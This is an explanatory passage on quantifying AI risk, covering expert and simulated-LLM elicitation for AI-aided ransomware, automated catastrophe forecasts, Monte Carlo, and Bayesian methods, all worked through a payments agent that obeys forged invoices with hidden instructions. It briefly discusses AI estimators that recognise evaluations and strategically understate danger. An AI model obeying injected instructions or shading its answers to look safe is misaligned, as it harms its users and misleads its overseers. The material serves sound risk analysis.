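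Good test questions are also hard to find. The company can look up last March's invoices, but no data exist on how much a future AI model will help a ransomware gang.

### Nine experts on ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used the IDEA protocol to get expert estimates for a scenario in which criminals in the middle of a five-level skill scale attack small companies. The experts estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage.

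The questions used benchmark tasks to describe AI capability. In a typical question from the companion paper on method by Murray and colleagues, experts assume that a certain task is the hardest coding task an AI model can solve, then estimate how likely a crime group with full access to the model would be to develop a given type of malware. To do this, they have to guess what else the model could do and how criminals would use it.

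The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work, which helps to explain why the other 34 did not. Each expert gave 50 estimates, for ten factors at five levels of AI capability, with ranges and reasons. They then met online for a discussion led by superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and made all their estimates again. The team gave the nine experts equal weight. If those who accepted were more worried about AI than those who didn't, the team could not have detected this by weighting their estimates differently.

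The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some of the difference is an artefact, as Murray and colleagues say, because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no such ceiling. The disagreement still matters because the total loss is calculated by multiplying these quantities by everything else. If one expert's estimate of the number of attackers is five times another's, the estimated total loss is also five times as large, all else being equal.

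The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they perhaps should if they respect their colleagues. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. This measures how people treat disagreement but is little evidence of who was right, since the whole group could be wrong. Experts also made plainer mistakes. One estimated a factor at a third of its pre-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

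An experiment in the companion paper seems more encouraging at first. Before adding the effect of AI, the team had an expert review a set of twelve baseline probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity.

This is very weak evidence because it comes from one person. Even if the three falsified figures counted as independent trials, a reviewer who spots only 37% of errors would catch all three about one time in twenty. The experiment also tested only the baseline, where experts can draw on years of real attacks. Catching a wrong figure there is much easier than estimating how much a future AI model will help attackers, which is what the risk model was built to do. Still, the result counts slightly against the worry that reviewers accept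 whatever figures a finished model contains.

### Simulated experts

The team had nine scenarios, but its nine human experts covered only one. For the other eight, it simulated experts with five instances of a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, each given a description of a different cybersecurity specialist to imitate. The team prompted each instance to analyze the benchmark task, make a first estimate, check it for overconfidence and give a final estimate. A second round did not improve the answers much, so the team used only one round.

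On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Their answers also varied less than the humans' did. They sometimes predicted that an AI model able to solve a harder task would provide less help, which makes no sense if that model can also solve all the easier ones.

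Although the probabilities agreed closely, the human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. This can happen because the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attempts by each and the damage are all 50% lower, their product is only an eighth as large.

Comparison with human experts is a weak test of a language model's estimates, because the experts disagree with each other. Lorenz and Fritz repeated an earlier study in which two panels of human experts had estimated how much AI would help someone to write malware. The two panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The estimates from a panel of simulated experts running on GPT-5.1 were only 5 points from the first panel's, and therefore much further from the second's.

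Lorenz and Fritz therefore also tested simulated experts on quantities that have known answers. The task was to predict an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the other agents' results. On three benchmarks, the two leading models in the test were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores would have been off by 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, most of the models' skill disappeared.

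That is evidence of a limited kind of skill, much of which seems to consist of knowing which AI models are good and placing a missing one among its neighbours. On one benchmark, the error was largest where the missing agent had beaten all the others, which forced the panel to extrapolate. Questions about future AI models nearly always require extrapolation. The ranges were also poor, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

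Lorenz and Fritz also reran the ransomware study with other language models and found a mistake that comparing the numbers alone would not have revealed. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000. The question was about the size of the payment, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel began by multiplying the two figures, which gives $165,000. Once the question was clarified, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level of capability. Multiplying by 30% makes an answer 70% too low, which matches the largest gap in the original comparison. It is unclear whether the same misreading caused that gap, since the original comparison used different language models.

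The case shows that an analyst can read simulated experts' reasoning, reword an ambiguous question and ask it again the same afternoon. This advantage has little to do with the simulated experts' accuracy. With human experts, the ambiguity might have come up in the discussion or remained in the data as apparent disagreement.

Simulating more experts with the same language model adds little variety. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of the group's views, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between language models hardly changed. Five personas on one language model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and their agreement is a bad measure of certainty.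 Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the spread in the first round and at the disagreement between language models.

### Asking AI about the risks of AI

A more basic objection is that the method is circular. Jackson and colleagues point out that the language model making the estimate is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. They also warn that more capable AI systems may recognise when they are part of an evaluation and could give biased or even strategic answers.

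Using language models to estimate the risks of AI systems raises two problems. First, the model may have the same weaknesses as the system it is assessing. If the payments company asks the language model that runs its agent how often the agent would obey a hidden instruction, the weakness that makes the agent easy to fool may also make the estimate too low. Second, an AI system with some reason to appear safe could deliberately understate how dangerous such systems are.

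Jackson and colleagues reply that the objection doesn't justify excluding simulated experts, because there are few human ones. They want to validate the simulated experts against known outcomes, use several methods side by side, and have people oversee the result. Murray and colleagues had one cybersecurity expert check all the simulated values for implausible ones, and argue that simulated experts only need to match human forecasters to be useful, since they are much faster and cheaper.

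These replies deal fairly well with shared ignorance. Tests on known quantities can expose it, and so can a language model from a different developer, although developers train on much of the same text. The replies deal less well with deliberate bias. An AI system that shaded its answers strategically would have no reason to do so on questions that somebody can check, so it could score perfectly on benchmarks and still be biased on everything else. The low estimates for ransomware don't show such a motive. The simulated experts gave an ordinary reason for them, which some human experts share, that solving competition puzzles is weak evidence of being able to carry out real attacks. But an analyst who relies on these estimates should at least know that they err in the direction that makes AI look safer.

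### Generalist forecasters and AIRO

Another response to the shortage of specialists is to ask people who are good at forecasting in general. Superforecasters have competed well with specialists on some questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute has used them for years. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes, included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. It later asked a similar mix of superforecasters and experts about biological risk. Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on doubted whether the skill extends to technical questions, such as how much a certain AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

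In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute automated this work with its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which publishes forecasts of catastrophes by four language models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists them as GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. They were the highest-scoring eligible models on an index of general capability, with one from each model family. The project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), says the models run every week. Each searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts.

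A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table shows the first published probabilities that AI will cause one, alongside the answers the institute's panel of human experts gave to a similar question a few months earlier.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | AIRO | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

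AIRO put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, while the experts put it at 4.2%. Subtracting the AI figures leaves roughly 2.5% and 2.2%, so nearly all the disagreement is about AI. AIRO's estimate was higher than the experts', whereas the simulated experts in the ransomware study gave lower estimates than the humans, so language models do not always rate AI risk lower than people do.

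The four language models' median estimate for 2050 was 6%, but their estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The other two must therefore lie between 4.5% and 7.5%, so three of the models roughly agreed and one was far below them. The four also come from only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, so their estimates are less independent than those of four unrelated models would be.

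AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI progress. Each language model forecasts the top score on the capability index six months ahead, then estimates the risk assuming progress is faster than expected. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Applying this factor to the headline figure would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

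The case for taking language models' forecasts seriously rests on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasts on questions whose answers later become known. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the test. This makes language models a credible source for similar questions.

Forecasters can usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened, but an AI catastrophe has no precedent and so no base rate. Small probabilities are also nearly impossible to check. The usual scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. If nothing happens, a forecast of 0.5% scores 0.000025 and a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004, a difference too small to notice beside the errors on everyday questions. Telling the two forecasters apart would take hundreds of comparable questions, and no such record exists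 for AI catastrophes. Over 200 questions, a forecaster who gives 0.5% each time expects one event, and a forecaster who gives 2% expects four.

A language model with web search can read the experts' public forecasts, and most other published opinion on the subject, before it answers. Its answer may then only summarize human opinion, so its agreement with the experts would be weak confirmation of their forecasts.

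AIRO could still be used to follow changes in its estimates, whatever one thinks of their level. A weekly series could show the effect of a serious incident or a sudden advance long before another expert panel could meet. But the institute picks the language models by their scores, so newer ones will presumably replace the present four. If a successor to Opus 5 gave 6% where Opus 5 gave 1.5%, the median could move although nothing in the world had changed. Running the old and new language models side by side for a few weeks would separate the effect of changing models from the effect of real events.

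## How Monte Carlo simulation combines uncertain estimates

The fraud investigator answered the question about the reviewer with a range, as most experts do. The company's potential annual loss from forged invoices depends on several such ranges. Multiplying all the low ends, and then all the high ends, gives limits that are much too wide. If each of three independent inputs has a 5% chance of falling below its low end, all three will do so only about once in 8,000 times. Multiplying the best estimates instead gives a single figure with no range, and that figure can be badly wrong.

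Monte Carlo simulation tries out random combinations of the inputs instead:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each uncertain input.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Calculate the loss that those values would produce.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times and keep a list of the losses.
5. Read the results off the list. Its average estimates the expected loss, the 95th percentile is the loss that 95% of the runs stay below, and the share of runs above a limit estimates the chance of exceeding it.

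A computer does everything except the first step, and most of the disagreement is about the first step.

### Turning an expert's range into a distribution

A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, so Murray and colleagues describe uncertain probabilities with beta distributions, which cannot go outside those limits. For the reviewer's miss rate $r$, the height of the curve is proportional to

$$r^{\alpha-1}(1-r)^{\beta-1}.$$

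With $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 10$, the curve peaks at 25%, the investigator's best estimate, and 90% of the probability lies between 11% and 49%, compared with the investigator's own 90% range of 8% to 48%. The fit is imperfect because the curve has two adjustable parameters, and the investigator supplied three numbers. The curve's mean is 29%, above the peak, because the curve stretches further to the right than to the left.

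For quantities with no natural ceiling, such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution. This is a beta curve stretched to run from a minimum $a$ to a maximum $b$, with its peak at $m$ and a mean of

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}.$$

If the company expects at least 100 forged invoices a year, most likely 200 and at most 600, the mean is 250. An expert who gives "lowest plausible" and "highest plausible" values admits that the truth may lie outside them, so the modeller has to find a lower minimum $a$ and a higher maximum $b$ that leave the right amount of probability beyond the expert's range.

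When several experts have given estimates, Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random for each run and draw every input from that expert's distributions. This keeps a pessimist's estimates together. If each input came from a different expert, high and low estimates would tend to cancel out, and the final range would be too narrow.

### A random number of losses of random sizes

A year's loss is uncertain in two ways: how many payouts there are, and how large each one is. Carpenter and colleagues borrow the standard insurance model for this, the compound Poisson process. If $N$ is the number of events in the year and $Z_i$ is the size of the $i$th loss, the total is

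$$X = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i.$$

When events happen independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, $N$ follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly $k$ events is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$. The event tree for the payments example gave an average of one wrongful payout a year. The chance of none is therefore $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The chance of exactly one is also 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%.

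For the sizes, the company's analyst has looked at fraud reports from similar firms and no longer believes the early guess of $10,000. Most of the reported payouts are modest and a few are enormous, which suggests a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. The analyst uses a median of $50,000 and a log standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.5, so about two-thirds of payouts fall between $11,000 and $224,000. The mean is

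$$\$50{,}000 \times e^{\sigma^2/2} = \$50{,}000 \times e^{1.125} \approx \$154{,}000.$$

With one payout a year on average, the expected yearly loss is also $154,000. Using the median payout instead would give $50,000, about a third of the correct figure, and using the most likely payout, at the curve's peak, would give only about $5,300. Such mistakes are easy to make with expert estimates. Murray and colleagues cite evidence that people asked for a central value tend to give the most likely one, and they warn that combining such values directly across experts and inputs is unsound. They use the best guess only to fit a curve, then draw values from it.

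A long simulation of the payments example would settle near these figures:

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Years with no payout | 37% |
| Median yearly loss | $25,000 |
| Average yearly loss | $154,000 |
| Loss exceeded in 5% of years | about $660,000 |
| Average loss in those worst 5% of years | about $1.5 million |
| Years with a single payout over $500,000 | 6% |
| Years with a total loss over $500,000 | between 7% and 8% |

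In finance, the loss exceeded in 5% of years is called the 95% value at risk, and the average loss in those years is called the expected shortfall. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, recommends both for AI. The expected shortfall is more informative here, because the worst 5% of years account for nearly half of the company's long-run losses. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, simulated insurance for AI agents and found that accurate estimates of expected loss kept the insurer solvent only if premiums also included a charge for the worst cases.

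The shape of the curve matters most in the tail. A PERT distribution has a fixed maximum, so no number of runs will produce a loss above it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks with very long tails, and suggest modelling the tails separately. Their experts gave ranges for the average damage per attack, which are little help in estimating how bad a single attack could be.

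The Poisson assumption that payouts are independent can also fail, because a forger who finds a layout that works will use it again. A Bayesian network can represent such shared causes. Carpenter and colleagues add a more basic condition, that the analyst must already know enough about what could go wrong to say how large the losses might be.

### How many runs are enough

A simulation gives slightly different answers each time because the draws are random. If the true chance of an outcome is $p$, the standard error of its estimate from $n$ runs is

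$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 runs, the estimated 6% chance of a payout over $500,000 has a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points. Most simulations of that length would give an estimate between 5.5% and 6.5%, which is accurate enough for any decision the company is likely to make. The average loss is harder to estimate because a few years with huge losses dominate it. Its standard error is about $4,700, or 3% of the average.

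Estimating the probability $p$ of a rare event takes far more runs. When $p$ is small, the error as a share of $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so an error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences in the simulation. For an event with a one-in-a-million chance, that means 100 million runs, which may take too long with a large model. PBL's *Strengths and limitations*, a short guide from the Dutch environmental assessment agency, recommends more efficient schemes such as Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's distribution into equally likely slices and draws once from every slice. This covers the inputs evenly but does not solve the problem of very rare outcomes. For those, analysts usually sample the dangerous values more often than their actual probability and give each such run less weight to compensate.

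Some results can be calculated exactly without simulation. In the payments example, formulas give the share of years with no payout, the average yearly loss and the chance of a single payout over $500,000. The analyst can check the simulation code against these three figures.

### Keeping chance and ignorance apart

So far the simulation has assumed an average of one payout a year. But that rate depends on the reviewer's miss rate, which nobody knows. If the reviewer checks four forged invoices a year, the fitted curve's range of 11% to 49% for the miss rate gives an average of 0.44 to 1.96 payouts a year.

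Two nested loops keep this ignorance separate from ordinary luck. The outer loop draws one possible miss rate. The inner loop holds that rate fixed and simulates, say, 10,000 years, which gives one estimate of the chance of a payout over $500,000. Repeating this with perhaps 1,000 draws of the miss rate gives 1,000 estimates, 90% of which lie between about 3% and 12%.

If the simulation instead drew a new miss rate for every simulated year, it would report a single chance of about 7%. That figure is reasonable as a forecast for next year, but it does not show that better information about the reviewer could raise or lower the estimate substantially.

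Murray and colleagues use one loop, which covers only ignorance. In each run they draw a value for every uncertain input and calculate the expected yearly harm, with no random variation from year to year. They list the two-loop version as a possible extension. But in the abstract of their methods paper they promise claims such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage, and a distribution of *expected* damage cannot support those. In the payments example, their approach would put the expected loss between $68,000 and $302,000 with 90% confidence. A manager might take that as the likely range for next year's bill, when the most common bill is zero and one year in twenty costs more than $660,000. The difference between expected and actual harm matters less for a type of attack that happens thousands of times a year, because good and bad luck mostly average out. Murray and colleagues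 recognise that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of exceeding a given amount.

The design of the loops can change the result greatly. Simon (1999), in *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond*, applied four designs to data from one polluted site in the United States. The estimates of high-end risk ranged from 2 to 33 in 10,000. The lowest came from the only design that let the contamination change over time, so the differences reflected assumptions about the site as well as the method of calculation.

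### Finding the input that drives the result

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input affects the output. The simplest version moves one input at a time from a low to a high value and keeps the others at their central values. In the payments example, the miss rate's range comes from the fitted curve, and the analyst guessed the ranges for the two numbers that describe payout size.

| Input | Range | Expected yearly loss | Chance of a payout over $500,000 |
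|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's miss rate | 11% to 49% | $68,000 to $302,000 | 3% to 12% |
| Median payout | $30,000 to $80,000 | $92,000 to $246,000 | 3% to 11% |
| Log standard deviation of payouts | 1.0 to 2.0 | $82,000 to $369,000 | 1% to 12% |

The input in the last row is the least intuitive, and probably the one the company has thought about least. It has the widest effect on both results, and it affects the chance of a very large payout far more than any other input does. A few dozen more fraud reports, especially of large frauds, might therefore be more useful than another afternoon with the investigator.

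Moving one input at a time misses effects that appear only when two inputs change together. Murray and colleagues use a measure called Borgonovo's delta, which compares the distribution of the result before and after learning the value of one input:

$$\delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\int \left| f_Y(y) - f_{Y|X_i}(y) \right| dy\right].$$

Here $f_Y$ is the density of the result, and $f_{Y|X_i}$ is its density once input $X_i$ is known. A delta of 0 means that knowing the input would not change the density of the result. In their cyber models, no single factor explained most of the uncertainty.

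It makes sense to check roughly which inputs most affect the answer before running the main simulation. PBL's *Guidance on application*, which restates rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency published in 1997, advises analysts to do this first and use distributions only for the influential inputs. Otherwise they may spend weeks eliciting a distribution for an input that hardly affects the answer. The two-loop design can also show which sources of epistemic uncertainty to work on. In a study of bacteria in a stream, *Two-phase Monte Carlo simulation for partitioning the effects of epistemic and aleatory uncertainty* identified cattle standing in the water as a larger source of epistemic uncertainty than runoff from cropland.

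### Simulation does not make up for missing data

Murray and colleagues expect even more from simulation than Touzet and colleagues do. They note that an argument with many uncertain steps rarely supports a confident conclusion, but believe that ranges combined with Monte Carlo simulation let them make overall claims "with high confidence".

In the payments example, increasing the number of runs from 10,000 to a million cuts the standard error of the 6% figure from 0.24 to 0.024 percentage points. The range due to ignorance of the miss rate stays at 3% to 12% however many runs are added. Watching the reviewer handle 100 test forgeries would change that range, because it would provide evidence about the miss rate.

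Murray and colleagues are right in a limited sense. An analyst can be very confident of a modest enough claim, such as that the expected loss is below $1 million, and simulation helps to work out how modest the claim has to be. But any overconfidence in the analyst's ranges will carry through to the result.

Ferson (1996) argues in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* that assumptions take the place of missing data, often without anyone noticing. He asked a mailing list of risk analysts about the product of two numbers, telling them only that one was between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied said the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Nearly a third wanted a probabilistic answer, and most of those treated every value in each range as equally likely. Their method makes products near the middle more probable than products near the ends, although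 nothing in the question supports that.

In his other example, which is more worrying for AI risk, he calculated how often the product of two inputs with exactly known distributions exceeds a limit. It does so 6.5% of the time if the inputs are independent, but the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 25% if nobody knows how they are related. Many analysts assume independence because software does so by default.

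Ferson treats probabilities as frequencies, a view he admits most theorists have abandoned. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief can defend the equal-likelihood assumption as a statement of ignorance. But assuming independence needs justification on either view. The payments model avoids part of this problem because each percentage in its event tree applies only to the invoices that reach that step.

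One alternative is to calculate the widest limits consistent with what is known, without choosing a single distribution. Ferson favours one such method, probability bounds analysis. It is safer, but for an AI model with a dozen poorly known inputs the limits may be so wide that they rule out almost nothing. Most assessors will go on using Monte Carlo. EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* calls it a viable tool "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions", and that condition seems about right.

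Unlike Monte Carlo simulation, running an AI agent through realistic mock deployments adds evidence. Each trial can teach the analyst something because nobody knows in advance what the agent will do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes using failure counts from these trials until insurers have enough claims to work from. It also proposes red-teaming to put an upper limit on the size of losses, but this is weaker evidence, because a failed attack shows only that this particular attack failed.

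### Borrowing data from something similar

When a system has no record of its own, an analyst can start from the record of a similar one. Paté-Cornell calls this surrogate data. She notes that designers of the first nuclear power plants learned from experience with the reactors in US Navy submarines, which was the best available.

Perrier calls the borrowed curves "lookalike" distributions and describes two ways to build them for AI. The first takes the distribution for an older, non-AI process and adds a small chance $\varepsilon$ of a much worse failure:

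$$F_{\text{AI}}(t) = (1-\varepsilon)\,F_{\text{old}}(t) + \varepsilon\,F_{\text{extreme}}(t).$$

The second assumes that the AI system behaves just like the process it replaces. It then refits the curve as data arrive and tests whether the curve's shape still matches.

Perrier illustrates this with an invented delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. In one version of the simulation, using AI at all three stages lowered the average outcome (a mixture of cost and delay) from 12.97 to 11.83 but raised the expected shortfall from 50.45 to 63.09. Perrier had assumed heavier tails from the start, choosing for example a 2% chance of an extreme delay in the warehouse. The simulation therefore shows what that assumption would imply for the whole business, but is not evidence that AI really fails less often but more severely. In a second version, which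 links the stages differently, using AI at all three stages made the average worse as well.

One of the borrowed curves also does the opposite of what Perrier intended. Ordinary forecasting errors have a standard deviation of 10, so their typical size is about 8. The "extreme" errors average only 3.74, so the rare disasters are usually smaller than the ordinary errors. Somebody would probably have noticed this with real data, but there are no observations to check an invented tail against, so analysts should at least compare its average size with that of the ordinary cases.

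Refitting the curve later is of limited help because rare failures take a long time to appear. If an AI system fails disastrously once in 1,000 uses on average, there is a 37% chance of seeing no disaster in the first 1,000. The borrowed curve would then fit the data very well but still leave out the disastrous failures, which matter most. Carpenter and colleagues call inferring future risks only from past ones the Lucretius problem. Borrowing a curve from a lookalike makes this problem worse because the past data come from a different system.

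Xu and colleagues borrow data more cautiously. No claims histories exist for AI agents, so they took the dollar scale of losses from 31 public cases and checked their categories of loss against 10,037 recorded security incidents. They did not use these records to estimate how often agents fail. In an expert review, 295 of 300 loss labels were accepted unchanged, but Xu and colleagues say this supports the labels, not the dollar amounts. They present the results as a way to compare methods of pricing and controlling the risk, not as final prices. They exclude open-ended agents, which have no comparable history.

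The same division works for the payments company. Its fraud reports come from firms where people paid the invoices. The size of a payout depends mostly on how large the company's invoices are, so those reports are a fair guide to it, at least until someone raises the agent's spending limit. They are a poor guide to how often payouts happen, because a trick that fools the agent will probably work again a minute later, even if it would fool only some clerks.

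## Bayesian updating and Bayesian networks

The payments company cannot use other firms' fraud reports to estimate how often its own agent will obey a forged invoice, so its analyst tests the agent. It obeys 2 of 100 forgeries, while the event tree used a guess of 10%. Bayes' rule determines how far, if at all, the analyst should move the estimate from 10% toward 2%.

For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

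$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

$P(H)$ is the prior, the probability of hypothesis $H$ before seeing evidence $E$, and $P(H \mid E)$ is the posterior, its probability after seeing $E$. Evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternatives. Touzet and colleagues consider Bayesian updating the natural framework for AI risk, because an expert's estimate can serve as the prior and each new test of the model as evidence.

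### Updating a failure rate

The agent's true rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the prior is a curve over all those values. A beta distribution makes the update easy. If the prior is Beta($a$, $b$) and the agent fails $x$ of $n$ independent tests, the posterior is

$$\text{Beta}(a + x,\; b + n - x).$$

*Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) applies the same rule to counts of adverse events. A Beta($a$, $b$) prior has mean $a/(a+b)$ and acts like $a + b$ imagined earlier tests with $a$ failures. An expert who is unsure of the 10% estimate might use Beta(1, 9), equivalent to ten tests, and a more confident one might use Beta(10, 90), equivalent to a hundred.

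| Prior | Prior mean | Posterior after 2 failures in 100 | Posterior mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | Beta(3, 107) | 2.7% | 0.8% to 5.7% |
| Beta(10, 90) | 10% | Beta(12, 188) | 6% | 3.5% to 9.0% |

Both experts started with an estimate of 10% and saw the same test results, but one now expects 0.27 wrongful payouts a year and the other 0.6. How firmly an expert holds an estimate can therefore matter as much as the estimate itself, which is one reason to ask experts for a range. More testing would bring their estimates closer. After 20 failures in 1,000 tests, the estimates would be 2.1% and 2.7%.

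The analyst can also check how plausible the test result was under each prior. The chance of two or fewer failures in 100 tests was 23% under Beta(1, 9) but only 1.6% under Beta(10, 90). Such an unlikely result suggests that the confident expert was wrong, or that the test forgeries were easier than the ones the expert had in mind.

### What a clean test allows

Suppose the agent had obeyed none of the 100 forgeries. If its true rate of obeying them is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{100}$, which equals 5% when $p$ is 2.95%. Any higher rate would make the chance less than 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3%. When an agent obeys none of $n$ forgeries, $3/n$ is a good approximation of this bound.

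A bound of 3% is not very reassuring. If the agent obeyed 3% of the roughly 40 forged invoices that pass the email filter each year, it would obey more than one a year. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 clean tests. For a failure so harmful that even one in a million is too many, it would need three million.

A prior helps only a little here. A Beta(1, 9) prior becomes Beta(1, 109), with a mean of 0.9% and a 95% upper bound of 2.7%. A much stronger prior would lower the bound further, but then most of the reassurance would come from the expert's judgment.

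### When the tests are unlike real use

The update assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the invoices the agent will handle. If the company made its 100 forgeries from five templates, it has learned less than the formula implies, because the agent may treat all forgeries from the same template alike.

An AI model may respond differently to the same input, so the two failures could mean that the agent always obeys two of the 100 forgeries, or that it obeys each of twenty forgeries one time in ten. The average failure rate is the same, but in the second case a forger who sends one of those twenty invoices ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

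*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) runs each prompt several times and keeps a separate beta distribution for each prompt. In a comparison of two models on 80 prompts, a single run favoured the first model on 41, which made the two look interchangeable. Repeated runs showed that the first model was usually better on 23 prompts and the second on about 20, with no consistent winner on the rest. In another test, an agent failed four tasks in a single run but solved two of them in at least 10 of 15 attempts. Repeated runs take more compute, but choosing each new prompt based on the results so far narrowed the estimates faster.

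More runs do not help if the test invoices are too easy. The company's staff made their forgeries from old templates, while criminals may have better tools. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that evaluators design most tests so that others can repeat and compare them, rather than to reflect how attackers adapt.

One common remedy is to give each test less weight. If the analyst counts the 100 tests as 20, Beta(1, 9) becomes Beta(1.4, 28.6), with a mean of 4.7%. This estimate is more cautious, but it still moves towards 2%, and further tests of the same kind would move it closer. Discounting treats the tests as weak evidence, but the main problem is that they measured something else. Modelling the difference between the test forgeries and the real ones would be better.

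### A network with a shared cause

The analyst now applies the 2% only to forgers with weak tools. Forgers with strong tools might use an AI model to copy a supplier's layout and hide instructions in the text. The analyst guesses that the agent obeys 18% of their invoices. If the two kinds of forger are equally common, the average is still 10%. Strong tools also make forgeries harder for the human reviewer to spot.

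A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram in which each variable is a node, and arrows run from each variable to the ones that depend directly on it. Every node has a table with its probabilities for each combination of its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete outcome:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(X_i \mid \text{parents of } X_i).$$

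The payments network has three variables, with one arrow from the attackers' tools to the agent and another from the tools to the reviewer.

| Attackers' tools | Chance | Agent obeys | Reviewer then misses it | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 18% | 40% | 7.2% |
| Weak | 50% | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Average | | 10% | 25% | 3.7% |

An analyst who treated the two steps as independent would multiply 10% by 25% and get 2.5%. The correct figure is 3.7%, because forgeries that fool the agent are more likely to fool the reviewer too. With 40 forgeries a year reaching the agent, the expected number of payouts is 1.48 a year rather than 1.0.

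The reviewer misses 37% (3.7/10) of the invoices that the agent obeys. A company that used the 25% miss rate from an ordinary mix of forgeries would underestimate its losses by about a third.

The network also works backwards. If the company discovers that the agent has obeyed a forgery, the probability that the forger had strong tools rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.18}{0.10} = 90\%.$$

The probability that the company faces capable attackers rises to 97% if the reviewer also missed the forgery, and is 86% if the reviewer caught it. Even a forgery that did no harm is therefore a strong sign of capable attackers.

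The chance of a year with many payouts, or with none, depends on how long the shared cause lasts. If the forgers' tools vary from one invoice to the next, the chance of five or more payouts in a year is about 2%. All forgers might instead have strong tools in some years and weak ones in others, perhaps because a criminal service sells the strong tools until the police shut it down. Expected payouts would still be 1.48 a year, but the chance of five or more would rise to 8%, and the chance of none would rise from 23% to 49%.

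### Large tables and missing loops

The payments network needs five probabilities. An analyst who made no assumptions about which variables affect each other would need more than a million to describe 20 yes-or-no variables. A network in which none of the 20 has more than two parents needs at most 80. This reduction makes it practical to model attacks with many steps. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues represent each of their scenarios as a Bayesian network.

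The saving disappears when one node has many parents, because each additional yes-or-no parent doubles its table. A node with ten parents has 1,024 rows, and no expert can give 1,024 careful answers. Modellers can shorten the table by assuming that each cause works separately. The medical networks studied by Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?*, use this shortcut, called a noisy-OR. Each cause has its own probability of producing the effect, and a "leak" probability covers causes that are not in the network. If hidden text makes the agent obey 15% of the time, a familiar supplier's name 5% and anything else 1%, the chance that it obeys an invoice with both features is

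$$1 - (0.85 \times 0.95 \times 0.99) \approx 20\%.$$

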